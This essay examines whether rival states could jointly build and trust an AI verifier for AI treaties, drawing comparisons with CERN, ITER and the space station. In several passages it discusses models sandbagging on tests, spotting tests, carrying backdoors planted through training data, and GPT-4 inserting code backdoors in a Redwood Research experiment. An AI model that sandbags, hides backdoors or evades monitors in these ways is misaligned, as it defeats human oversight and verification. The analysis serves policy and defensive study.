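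In December 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an exercise that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Even with good access, the auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others.

Detection may also be getting harder as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than the institute's researchers had expected. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers still cannot guarantee that a model will do what they intend, and models have done something else in recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing.

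A model might also be able to tell tests from real work. It wouldn't necessarily behave differently in the two, but its good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real work. ITER's engineers did not have this problem with magnets, which cannot detect that they are being tested. A verifier's builders could reduce the problem because its task is so narrow. They could write test cases in exactly the same format as real inspection records and mix the two for as long as the verifier is in use. That would make tests harder for the model to recognise, but it would not protect against a backdoor triggered by a condition that only one government knows.

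### Whether the United States and China could trust one model

In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, said he expects this problem to be fairly easy once AI science is mature, because each country could then train its own AI adviser using textbook methods. The problem is harder before then, when countries may need an agreement most and one of them may be well ahead.

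Shulman compares an AI model with a large commercial program such as Windows. Russian or Chinese security agencies can search Windows for flaws, and if they find a deliberate one they can stop buying American software. But they can't find every flaw, so an unsuccessful search doesn't show that the program is safe. An AI model is harder to check because it can have a backdoor in its weights as well as in the software that runs it. Shulman thinks the stakes are also higher than with most equipment, because hidden control over AI that a state depends on could bring far more power than sabotaging some of Boeing's systems.

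Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that each government could inspect all the data and feedback that went into the model, retrain it from scratch and confirm that the weights were the same. Programmers do something similar when they compile published source code themselves and compare the result with the program on sale.

If both governments get identical weights by retraining the model with the agreed data and procedure, nobody has swapped the file or secretly given the model extra training. But if the backdoor is in the data, retraining will reproduce it. The governments would then have to find it by inspecting the data, and Shulman thought Wiblin was too optimistic about that. People have deliberately slipped vulnerabilities into open-source programs, even though anyone could read the code. Shulman doubted that even a record of every change to a program and every meeting of its programmers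 would necessarily be enough.

Shulman's objection also weakens a proposal in *In Which Areas* to develop verification tools in the open and pay large rewards to people who find flaws. Both measures make it riskier to plant a backdoor, but neither shows that a tool has no backdoor. Still, Shulman agrees that records help. The more records there are of how a model was made, the more places a saboteur might slip up, and a state that would be badly embarrassed by discovery might decide not to try.

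The problem is hardest when one side leads and will not hand over its weights. The government that is behind is less able to assess the model, and the leader gets much of its bargaining power from its weights. Wiblin's remedy would require the leader to reveal how it made the model as well as the model itself. Shulman suggests that the weaker side could still learn something by using its own models to cross-examine one it doesn't trust, but expects this to bridge only part of the gap.

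A verifier partly avoids this difficulty because it doesn't have to be either country's best model. The leading country could contribute an older model, or one that both sides can already download, and give up little. But its rival would still be relying on a model from a country that is better at training models, and presumably at hiding things in them.

### Joint training under seal

*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, proposes that the two sides work side by side on an AI for checking nuclear warheads and then lock up the result. The AI would determine whether an object contains enough highly enriched uranium to sustain a chain reaction.

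Inspectors would place a neutron source next to the object. Neutrons from the source would split uranium-235 nuclei, releasing more neutrons, which would pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes. The inspected party would have filled 60 per cent of the holes in a secret random pattern, scrambling the image so that inspectors could not work out the warhead's shape. Behind the wall, 1,024 detectors without electronics would register neutrons as bubbles. A neural network would take the counts as input and output yes or no.

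The inspected party would first declare its nuclear material. Both sides would then simulate the measurement for many real and fake warheads, train the network on the results and seal the program. They would also prepare the wall's plastic rods and the detectors together, with random checks.

So far the scientists have tested the scheme only in simulation. In one fake warhead they cut the uranium's enrichment from about 96 per cent to 49 per cent, and in another they removed 4 of its 12 kilograms of uranium. They report that the network can distinguish such fakes from real warheads, but they give no accuracy figure. The Star described the accuracy as extremely high. It noted that the Chinese military and other countries, above all the United States, still needed persuading.

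Lyu and colleagues also simulated loose uranium of the same mass and enrichment as a warhead's. They wanted the network to count it as real, since this would suggest that the verdict doesn't depend on the secret design. This makes sense for a check on nuclear material, but under a treaty that counts warheads, a state could submit loose uranium and keep the weapon's other components.

The scheme takes from cryptography the idea of repeating a challenge until a cheat is very unlikely to pass every round by luck. A cheat with an even chance of passing one round has one chance in 65,536 of passing sixteen, but only if the rounds are independent. A network that accepts a particular fake once, because of a backdoor or just a blind spot, may well accept it all sixteen times.

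Joint training has an advantage here because the physics of neutrons is public. Each side can write its own simulation, produce as many labelled examples as it likes and train a rival network for comparison, all without data from the other. An AI verifier for AI agreements has no such physics to use. Its examples of permitted and forbidden training would come largely from the parties' own laboratories, or from small training runs that might not resemble the large ones. Sealing doesn't help, because it preserves whatever the builders put in, including a backdoor.

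Kowitt and colleagues, at MIT and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, took the opposite approach and removed every digital part from the processing of the measurements. Their warhead-checking device consists of about 500 ordinary electronic components, each roughly a centimetre across, which inspectors can X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal that might reveal secrets. The device counts neutrons that arrive within agreed intervals and shows the total on a row of lights. In a trial, it distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium from plates of depleted uranium. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still tamper with a component before delivery, and they have yet to write rules for certifying the device. The two sides would at least know what they had to check, but an AI that reads training logs cannot be nearly this simple.

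### Separate computers and shared glass

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, advises the field to stop putting much effort into complex chips that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding a circuit or changing its layout. Arms-control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The flexHEG proposal, which puts a guarantee processor beside every AI chip, depends on solving this problem. Cankaya tries to avoid it with a design for checking data centres in which each state uses computers it trusts and the computers check one another. The design relies on the connections between the computers, which can be extremely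 simple.

The shared parts would be mostly optical. The simplest kind of splitter consists of glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one fibre comes out of two. It contains no circuits in which to hide a backdoor, and both sides can examine it under a microscope. An inspection would work roughly like this:

1. A simple device copies the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world, and computes hashes of it. The inspected party keeps the traffic itself.
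2. The hashes leave on a fibre that a splitter divides between the two governments. The inspected party computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the device is sending nothing else.
3. Later, the inspecting party picks some hashes at random. The inspected party must bring the matching data into a sealed audit room inside its own data centre. If it cannot, it has failed the inspection.
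4. The inspected party, the inspecting party and a third party each have a computer in the room. Each computer repeats the declared work and checks, perhaps with an AI, whether the agreement allows it.
5. If the verdicts match, a short message goes to both governments. If they differ, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins.

Repeating the work of a large model takes powerful AI chips, which a state may have to buy from abroad. Cankaya would therefore put a small, trusted computer in charge of them. The computer would give the chips the inputs but not the inspected party's declared answer, and would itself compare that answer with theirs. A sabotaged chip could still give a wrong answer, but it could not copy the declared one.

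Separate computers make a backdoor less useful. A state that planted one in a single shared verifier could obtain a clean report on itself. With separate computers, it could make its own machine report no violation, but its rival's machine would still report one, so the most the state could achieve that way would be a dispute.

Secrets could still leak from the room, because the inspecting party's computer would read the inspected party's weights and customer data there. Each message would pass through the inspected party's equipment, which would regenerate the signal and send it at a batched or random time, removing anything hidden in the light or the timing. A splitter would return a copy to the sender to show that the message's contents had not changed. A computer could still leak one bit by failing on purpose, so the parties would agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

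Cankaya presents the design as a draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes. Nobody has yet tested the whole design against a determined state. Training is harder to cover than answering users' requests, because the chips exchange far more data during training. Different chips also round numbers differently, which makes a calculation hard to repeat exactly, although one research system has obtained identical outputs from several Nvidia chips. Guards, cameras and inspections would have to stop anyone from running a cable around the splitters.

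A shortage of Chinese verification researchers is also a constraint. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a Berkeley workshop where about 40 people largely agreed on a similar design that doesn't require trusting either side's chips. They also concluded that mainland China had essentially no community working on verifying AI treaties. *In Which Areas* notes that American and Chinese AI researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, but a verifier also needs Chinese engineers who have studied its weaknesses for themselves. Otherwise, Beijing would have to take the word of foreigners.

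### What a run of clean audits proves

Random audits can put an upper limit on how much cheating has gone undetected. If a fraction p of a state's records contain violations, the chance that n random audits all miss them is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So if n audits find nothing, the inspecting party can say with 95 per cent confidence that violations make up less than about 3/n of the records. The limit is about 1 per cent after 300 clean audits and about 0.03 per cent after 10,000.

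The number of audits doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, so the method takes little work even at a large one, but the amount of cheating that could remain grows with size. In a data centre that handles 100 million requests a day, cheating on 1 per cent of them would affect a million requests a day.

The rule also assumes that each audit recognises any violation it samples. If the verifier recognises only half of the violations it checks, 300 clean audits support a limit of 2 per cent, and if it recognises a tenth, the limit rises to 10 per cent. Sampling more records can make up for these misses if they are random. But if a backdoor makes the verifier approve every violation of some kind, clean audits provide no evidence about that kind, however many records are sampled.

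Separate computers help here because the inspecting party relies on a verifier that it built itself, though that verifier may still have unintended blind spots. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch would be the use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, since the computation would look normal and the verifier would have to judge what it was for. The inspected party would therefore keep its records so that better software could examine them again later, and a cheat would have to avoid detection by future verifiers as well as the present one.

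### Whether separate verifiers are still jointly built

If "jointly built" means that rival states design, train and control the verifier together, Cankaya's system only partly qualifies. The governments would jointly design the audit room, the connections, the sampling rules and the permitted messages, and neither could run an inspection alone, but each would train its own AI.

This design is much closer to the space station than to ITER, because each partner builds its own segment and the segments meet at an interface simple enough for both partners to check. At ITER, one member's component becomes a vital part of everyone's machine. That method wouldn't work for the AI, because neither government could establish that the other's component was clean. It could work for the splitters and cables, which engineers can test much as they test a magnet.

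Separate models would also let each government keep its detection methods secret, but their verdicts would have to match. Models that different countries train on different data will sometimes disagree about the purpose of a training run, even when both governments are honest, whereas computers that repeat the same calculation should, with care, get the same numbers. People outside the room could not tell an honest disagreement from one that a cheating state had arranged. The parties would have to restrict the verifiers to questions on which independently trained models almost always agree, and those questions may not cover some of the violations the parties most want to catch.

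## Slow hardware cycles and fast-changing AI systems

If the United States and China accept a verifier, whether one shared model or one for each side, they will have to keep it accurate as the AI systems it inspects change. CERN, ITER and the International Space Station replace their main equipment over years or decades, and their members have put up with the wait.

### How long the facilities take

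CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994. The first beams circulated in September 2008, and physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012. The last beams before its upgrade ran on 27 June 2026, according to CERN Courier's *The LHC completes its third run* (2026). Workers will replace 1.2 kilometres of magnets and other components. CERN expects the upgraded collider to start in 2030, with up to ten times the collision rate of the original design.

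Even routine maintenance can wait for years. CERN's *The road to HiLumi* (2026) describes a tracking device that engineers installed in 2020, about 45 centimetres from the point where the beams collide. They could not reach it again until this year's shutdown. Two of the larger detectors were showing radiation damage by late 2024, and according to MIT's *LHC completes Run 3 Proton-Proton collisions* (2026), the shutdown came just in time to prevent worse damage.

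ITER has taken longer still. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev called for international cooperation on fusion at their Geneva summit in November 1985, but the members did not sign the founding agreement until 2006. A 2016 schedule set the first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, for December 2025, and fusion with deuterium and tritium, the fuel that most planned power plants would use, for 2035 (Nuclear News, *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035*, 2024). ITER's leaders shelved that schedule in 2024. Their new plan postpones the start of research to 2034, with full magnetic energy in 2036 and deuterium-tritium fusion in 2039, according to slides by Becoulet, of the ITER Organization. ITER's director-general, Barabaschi (2025), reports that the council has signalled overall approval of the plan.

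In late November 2026, workers spent 24 hours installing the seventh of ITER's nine main modules, which weighs about 1,400 tonnes with its lifting gear. The last two should be in place by the second quarter of 2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'* (2026).

In January 1984, Reagan told NASA to build a space station. The first module reached orbit nearly fifteen years later, in November 1998. The station will come down around the beginning of the 2030s, after more than thirty years in orbit.

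### Why the facilities can afford to be slow

Protons will behave the same way in 2030 as they did in 1994, so physicists can still use a collider that takes fourteen years to build to study the questions it was designed for. Old data also remain useful, and physicists expect to keep analysing the collisions of the past four years well into the 2030s. According to Nuclear Engineering International, ITER abandoned its 2025 start because it would have meant running a machine with known defects. The delay is expensive, but fusion physics will be the same in 2034. If the parties to an AI agreement found defects in their verifier and the repair took nine years, they would have no sound verifier during that time.

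Nobody is trying to defeat these instruments, either. Radiation wears out CERN's detectors, but engineers can predict the damage and plan for it. Several private companies hope to produce fusion power before ITER does. If one succeeds, ITER's results will be less useful but still true.

Slow hardware cycles may even keep members in a project. A government that has spent twenty years making reactor components gets little for its money if it leaves before the reactor starts. ITER (2026) reports that senior representatives of all seven members, including rivals, met in June to review progress. If a verifier needed replacing every year, each party would have a yearly chance to reconsider taking part.

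### What a verifier has to keep up with

New chips may move data and draw power in unfamiliar patterns, so a verifier that recognises training on one generation could misread the next. Training methods also change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concentrates on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, partly because its size sometimes serves as a proxy for risk. Scher and Thiergart warn that agreements may later have to focus on post-training, which refines the resulting model, or on inference, which means running it. A verifier that recognises only large pre-training runs would then monitor the wrong stage. Stronger models could also help a state falsify records or search for a verifier's blind spots. Protons at CERN don't adapt to avoid detection, but a state can change its behaviour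 because of the verifier, for instance by adopting a method that it doesn't recognise.

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year and 32-fold in eighteen months. If the trend lasted for the four years of the collider's shutdown, which is uncertain, horizons would grow about ten-thousandfold.

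The time horizon measures what models can do, not how hard they are to verify, so a tenfold longer horizon does not make a training log ten times harder to check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score the results, and that models do worse on messier work.

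Tenfold increases in time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of 10 per cent either way would put annual growth between eightfold and thirteenfold.

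METR's own tests show more directly how quickly a check on AI can go out of date, even when no government is trying to defeat it. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and later enlarged its set of tasks. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger set, and by November it needed harder tasks.

The pace may also be increasing. METR studied AI development at Anthropic in October 2026 and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably comes from AI's own contribution to the research, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted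 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The builders of a verifier would face the same problem, because to estimate how long a version will stay adequate, they need to know which training methods a rival is about to use, and the rival has good reason to hide them.

### Every update reopens the checks

Arms-control specialists call it certification when the inspected party confirms that an inspection device leaks no secrets, and authentication when the inspecting party confirms that it reports accurately. Under a mutual agreement, each state both inspects and is inspected, so two states have to complete four checks before a version of the device goes into service.

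Suppose that laboratories in one country adopt a training method that the verifier does not recognise. The parties would have to go through something like this:

1. They agree that the verifier needs an update, which may require the inspected state to describe a method it would rather keep secret.
2. They collect examples of the new method, search them for tampering and retrain the model.
3. Each state certifies the new version.
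4. Each state authenticates it, on familiar kinds of evidence as well as the new kind, because retraining can change the model's answers to both.
5. If either state finds a fault, the builders correct it and everyone returns to step 3.
6. Inspectors install the approved file at every site and confirm its hash.

Engineers who replace one of CERN's magnets don't have to repeat the acceptance tests on all the others. But retraining an AI model can change weights throughout it, so tests of the old version are poor evidence about the new one. Each update is also a new chance to plant a backdoor, so a state that fears one can't rely on the previous version having seemed clean.

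If a version stays adequate for A months after its builders finish it, and checking takes C months, it is useful for A − C months. If A is 12 and C is 3, that leaves 9 months of service. If checking takes 12 months, the version is out of date on the day both governments approve it.

The parties can check the next version while the present one is in service. To avoid gaps, they have to finish a new version every A − C months, so on average they will have C/(A − C) versions under examination at any time. With A at 12, the burden grows slowly at first and then very fast:

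| Months of checking (C) | Months of service (A − C) | Average number of versions under examination |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 |
| 12 | 0 | No schedule avoids a gap |

Shortening A has a similar effect. If faster progress cut A from 12 months to 6, a three-month check would leave 3 months of service instead of 9.

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured A or C for a real verifier. The formula also treats a version as adequate up to a fixed date and useless afterwards. A real verifier would probably deteriorate gradually, and the parties might not notice until it had missed something. They would have to guess A in advance, and it would be safer to underestimate it.

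### Shortening the check

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon. This suggests a minimum for C, since METR tests for only one property and doesn't have to satisfy a hostile government. The thousand or so runs are already automated and should take about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to review any run in which the model may have cheated.

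States could automate more of the review, perhaps with AI. But both governments would then have to trust the checking software, and its updates would also need checking. A builder who knows the standard tests can also train a verifier specifically to pass them.

Another option is to make only small changes. The builders could freeze the model and update the lists and rules around it, for example by adding a new chip's specifications, and each state would check just the change. This should work well for simple additions, but even a small change to the model can be dangerous, since a few hundred training documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. Small changes also accumulate, and after twenty of them both governments may be relying on a combination that nobody has tested as a whole. A full check once a year, with small updates in between, would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

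The parties could also start checking before the verifier is finished, by having inspectors from both sides watch the training. This would leave less to examine afterwards, but each side would learn more about the other's methods, and inspectors would be under pressure to approve any late correction without checking it fully.

None of these measures helps if one government wants the check to take longer. The slowest party sets C, and a state that does not want to be subject to a better verifier can keep raising objections. A deadline would stop it from stalling, but would also force a state with genuine doubts to open its data centres to a machine it did not trust.

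### Tasks for which an old verifier will do

For some tasks, a verifier does not have to improve at about the same rate as the models it inspects, contrary to the assumption made so far.

According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start visiting data centres to count chips immediately. They would also install security cameras to make sure that declared chips stayed there. The cameras would work equally well as the AI models running on the chips changed. Some later chips could also show their location by how quickly they respond to signals from servers around the world. That method would be less intrusive, but a state that extracted a chip's private key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

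Scher and Thiergart also discuss restricting training without reading the code. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text a model exchanges with users, but could not efficiently carry the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when many groups train one model together. Inspectors would need to check the cables, but the cables' capacity does not depend on how clever the model is.

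Power use is harder to interpret. The meters are simple, and states could fit some kinds to existing data centres, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out. But Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would struggle to tell one kind of work from another by power use alone if a government were trying to disguise the work. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record how each kind of work uses power on those machines.

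The limits that the instruments enforce can become outdated even while the instruments still work. Better algorithms let a state train a stronger model with the same number of chips, and better methods of distributed training let it spread the work over slower connections. The chip count would still be correct, but the permitted number of chips would let a state do more than the negotiators intended. The parties would need to lower the limit, which is a political problem, but they could keep the counting equipment without certifying it again.

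For simple measurements, old equipment can be better than new. *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019) describes a device for checking warheads that Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in early Apple computers. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, so specialists can compare a chip with its design under a microscope. Those who made the chips decades ago didn't know they would be used to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to sabotage them for that purpose. Inspectors can buy the chips second-hand, which makes it hard for a government to know which ones to tamper with.

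A 6502 can compare a measurement with a limit, keep a tally of chips, or add up readings from a power meter. It cannot run a language model, because it can directly address only 64 kilobytes of memory. A small model with a billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 15,000 times as much.

An old AI model might be a better verifier than a new one for some of the same reasons. A company that released its model before anyone proposed the agreement probably did not design it to misjudge evidence about the agreement, and both governments may already have copies. But the model's training data would not cover later training methods, and each government would have had years to study the model's mistakes.

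### Weaker systems that check stronger ones

Some verification needs less power than the work it verifies, and for arithmetic this is a mathematical fact. Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose that a data centre declares that matrix X times matrix Y equals Z, where each has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about two trillion operations. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quicker check. The inspector picks a random column r of zeros and ones and tests whether

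X(Yr) = Zr

If Z is wrong, the two sides differ at least half the time. Twenty independent random columns would therefore miss a wrong answer less than once in a million. The twenty tests take about 12 billion operations, less than a hundredth of the original work.

The inspector must pick the columns after the data centre has declared Z. The inspector must also allow for rounding by AI chips, which leaves a little room for cheating. Within those limits, a modest computer can check a far more powerful one. But the method only confirms that the declared calculation is correct. It can't show whether the agreement allows that calculation or whether the data centre also did something else.

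For questions of judgement, the most promising idea is Shulman's suggestion that a weaker model cross-examine a stronger one. He argues in his 80,000 Hours interview that checking a chain of reasoning can be easier than finding it. The weaker model could require evidence for each step and look for inconsistencies. The stronger model would have to follow rules that make lies hard to sustain, such as stating its hypotheses before an experiment and running it on camera.

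Under a comparable rule in science, a journal accepts a study based on its plan, before the researchers have any results. According to Shulman, about half of the findings in prestigious journals hold up when others repeat the study, while studies under this rule hold up about as well as they should. The rule helps because it gives researchers less room to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

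Shulman proposes to test such rules by training a strong model to deceive and seeing whether it can fool a weaker judge. He mentions an early experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to slip backdoors into computer programs while researchers tested ways to catch them. These methods made some progress but were not perfect. A verifier would face much stronger models than GPT-4, and it could fall further behind them each year that its builders left it unchanged.

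Cross-examination is suited to checking claims that a state has chosen to make. A verifier could ask why a training run used certain data, or why a safety test gave a surprisingly low score, and compare the answer with the records. It would be much less useful for finding what a state has left out, such as an undeclared data centre, because there would be no claim about it to contradict. It also requires the inspected state to let its best model answer a rival's questions. The dispute over distillation showed that governments now regard this as a risk in itself.

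The parties would therefore most want an AI for the tasks most exposed to rapid change, which are recognising a forbidden purpose in an unfamiliar training log and recognising a dangerous ability that a model is hiding.

### Renewal under a lasting agreement

The facilities also change more than their timelines suggest. CERN has closed old accelerators and opened new ones under its 1953 convention, and the tunnel that now holds the Large Hadron Collider housed an earlier machine until 2000. ITER's engineers changed the material of the reactor's inner wall from beryllium to tungsten without its members needing a new treaty.

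One of CERN's current upgrades is quite close to what a verifier would need. CERN's two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, each have a trigger, which selects the collisions to record and discards the rest. About 60 pairs of protons now collide each time two bunches cross. After the upgrade, 140 to 200 pairs will collide, and the triggers will have to select from more than five billion collisions a second. Both experiments are completely replacing their triggers, along with large parts of their detectors.

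A trigger resembles a verifier in that people rely on its selection without seeing most of what it examined. If it wrongly discards a collision, nobody can recover the data. But no member of CERN gains from a trigger that throws away discoveries, so the members can leave its replacement to the engineers. The experiments also have four years without collisions to install and test the new trigger.

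The parties to an AI agreement could copy the legal arrangement. Their treaty would state what the verifier must establish, and it would create a joint body to approve new versions so that legislatures would not have to ratify every update. It could also allow separate certification for the parts that change slowly and those that change quickly. Chip counters and cameras might stay in service for a decade under a single certification, while the AI that reads training logs would be updated and recertified much more often. If a new version of the AI failed its checks or arrived late, the parties would no longer know how the chips were being used, but they would still know how many there were.

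## Military stakes and the incentive to cheat or leave

Even an accurate, up-to-date verifier is of little use if the states it inspects cheat or leave. CERN, ITER and the International Space Station have kept most of their members for decades, and one explanation is that no member could gain much military advantage by cheating or leaving. If so, they are poor precedents for an AI verifier, because governments may expect AI to decide future wars. Two episodes provide a rough test of this explanation. In 1958 CERN's members considered a project with close links to weapons, and in 2022 Russia, which took part in all three facilities, launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

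### The fusion project that CERN turned down

From the early 1950s, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union studied fusion in secret, mainly to build hydrogen bombs. In 1958 they published much of their work on magnetic confinement, the approach ITER now uses, in which strong magnets hold the hot fuel in place. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) describes what happened when CERN then considered entering the field.

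CERN had its own reason to be interested in fusion. Its first big accelerator was nearly finished, and its managers feared that their best engineers would leave once there was nothing left to build. In May 1958 the managers and Euratom, the new atomic energy community of six continental states, planned a joint study that could recommend a European fusion centre. CERN members outside Euratom blocked the plan in June. A week later CERN's council accepted a British alternative, a study group that would survey the field but do no research and make no binding decisions. Euratom could only send observers.

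An adviser to the British delegation admitted privately that others might see its efforts as "sabotage" of what the French and Italians wanted. Within days of the council's decision, Britain and the United States signed a defence agreement that restored their nuclear collaboration. Hof concludes that Britain was unwilling to share its fusion expertise because it wanted to remain America's privileged nuclear partner and the leading nuclear power in Europe. In 1959 CERN's own managers advised against entering a field with commercial and strategic importance, and the study group did not recommend a joint laboratory. Britain built a national laboratory at Culham, near Oxford.

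This supports the view that military stakes obstruct cooperation, especially since Britain was holding back from allies. But Hof also gives other causes. Nobody knew which type of fusion device would work, so there was no obvious machine to build together. Scandinavian physicists worried that fusion would weaken CERN's main research. Britain also hoped to make money from fusion power.

The obstacle did not last. By 1970 Britain's atomic energy authority thought closer collaboration was important because the next experiments would need very large equipment. Britain joined Euratom's programme in 1973, and a joint European fusion machine started up at Culham in 1983. Meanwhile, governments kept secret much of the work on another approach to fusion, which compresses the fuel with lasers or particle beams, because its physics is so close to that of a bomb. They could share fusion research once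 they had separated out the part most relevant to weapons.

### How the facilities treated Russia after 2022

The invasion of Ukraine gave Western governments the same reason to end cooperation with Russia at all three facilities, but they did so only at CERN.

Russia was never a member of CERN. Its institutes took part under a five-year agreement that renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' written notice, as CERN (2023) explained when its council decided not to renew. In March 2022 the council had ruled out new collaborations with Russia, according to CERN Courier, but it let the existing agreement run until 30 November 2024. CERN could therefore end the relationship without breaking the agreement. Moscow called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised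 by Moscow* (2024).

CERN could absorb the end of its cooperation with Russia. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that CERN and its partners had to find 2.3 million Swiss francs a year to run experiments, and another 50 million over time for equipment that Russia had promised. About 90 scientists from Russian institutes found posts elsewhere and stayed on at CERN, while others spent the last years of the agreement handing over their tasks. The break was also incomplete, because CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, which is formally an international organisation but gets nearly 80 per cent of its budget from Russia.

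Russia's position at ITER is much stronger. It is a founding member, and a White House spokesperson said in 2022 that ITER has no provision for expelling one, according to Ambrose of the American Institute of Physics. The other members also needed Russia's components. Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022) reported that Russia shipped one of ITER's six ring magnets to France in November 2022, more than eight months into the war. The magnet is nine metres wide, and no other member had a spare.

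Some Europeans dislike the arrangement. European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026) describes ITER as a sanctions exception for Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company that supervised the magnet's construction. The Swedish MEP Teodorescu Måwe (2025) called Russia's membership deeply problematic in a question to the European Commission, *Russia's involvement in ITER*, but accepted that excluding one party would in practice put the whole project at risk. Russia remains an active member. Its science minister visited the site in July 2026 and called ITER "a unique space of trust", according to ITER (2026).

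Any space station partner may legally leave on a year's notice, but leaving was much harder in practice because the Russian and American segments depend on each other and people from both countries were living aboard. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the head of Roscosmos publicly asked who would stop the station from falling on America or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. His successor announced that July that Russia would leave after 2024. But that same month NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crew members, and Russia later committed to staying until 2028.

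Depending on a partner doesn't always prevent a split. In 2022 the European Space Agency broke off a joint Mars mission for which Russia was to supply the rocket and the landing platform, and its rover now won't launch until at least 2028. Perhaps the space station partnership held because a crew in orbit can't wait for a new partner the way a rover in storage can.

The military stakes were modest at all three facilities, so contracts and components better explain why only CERN broke with Russia. CERN's agreement with Russia was about to expire, and others could take over Russia's work. Neither was true of ITER, and the station's partners could not separate their halves without endangering both. Low stakes may still have been necessary for ITER and the station to keep working with Russia. If Western governments had thought that ITER was helping Russia to win the war, they would probably have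 found a way to stop it, whatever the agreement allowed.

### A member that left and a country kept out

The United States has already left ITER once. It had been designing the reactor with Europe, Japan and Russia since 1992, but Congress balked at an estimated cost of about 10 billion dollars and cut off funding in 1998. Construction had not begun, so the United States lost little by leaving. The other partners went on to design a smaller machine at roughly half the price, and in January 2003 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would return.

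The 2006 ITER agreement made leaving difficult and expensive. Article 26 (text on EUR-Lex) barred members from giving notice of withdrawal until the agreement had been in force for ten years, a period that ended in October 2017. A member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction, and the host, the European Union, may not leave. But a member's legislature can hold up the project even if the member stays. For 2008, the White House asked Congress for about $160 million for ITER and got less than $11 million.

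ITER's members will soon have another chance to end the project. The agreement runs for 35 years, until October 2042, and reserves the last five for shutting the reactor down. But on the present schedule, the reactor's most important experiments, with deuterium and tritium, don't start until 2039. Unless France accepts a much shorter shutdown, the council will have to extend the agreement. It must decide to do so unanimously by October 2036, so any member, including Russia, could veto the extension.

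China has never been a partner in the space station and has built its own. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment, a clause Congress puts in NASA's budget, has barred the agency from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without specific authorisation. NASA can proceed without that authorisation if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that an activity carries no risk of passing on technology that matters to national or economic security. It did so in 2023 to let American researchers apply for Chinese moon samples.

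The amendment weakens the space station as a precedent for an AI verifier, because the United States excluded the country it would need as a partner in a verifier. The amendment wouldn't apply to the verifier itself, which NASA would be unlikely to build, but Congress, which passed the amendment, would have to fund the American share.

### How the projects kept military work outside

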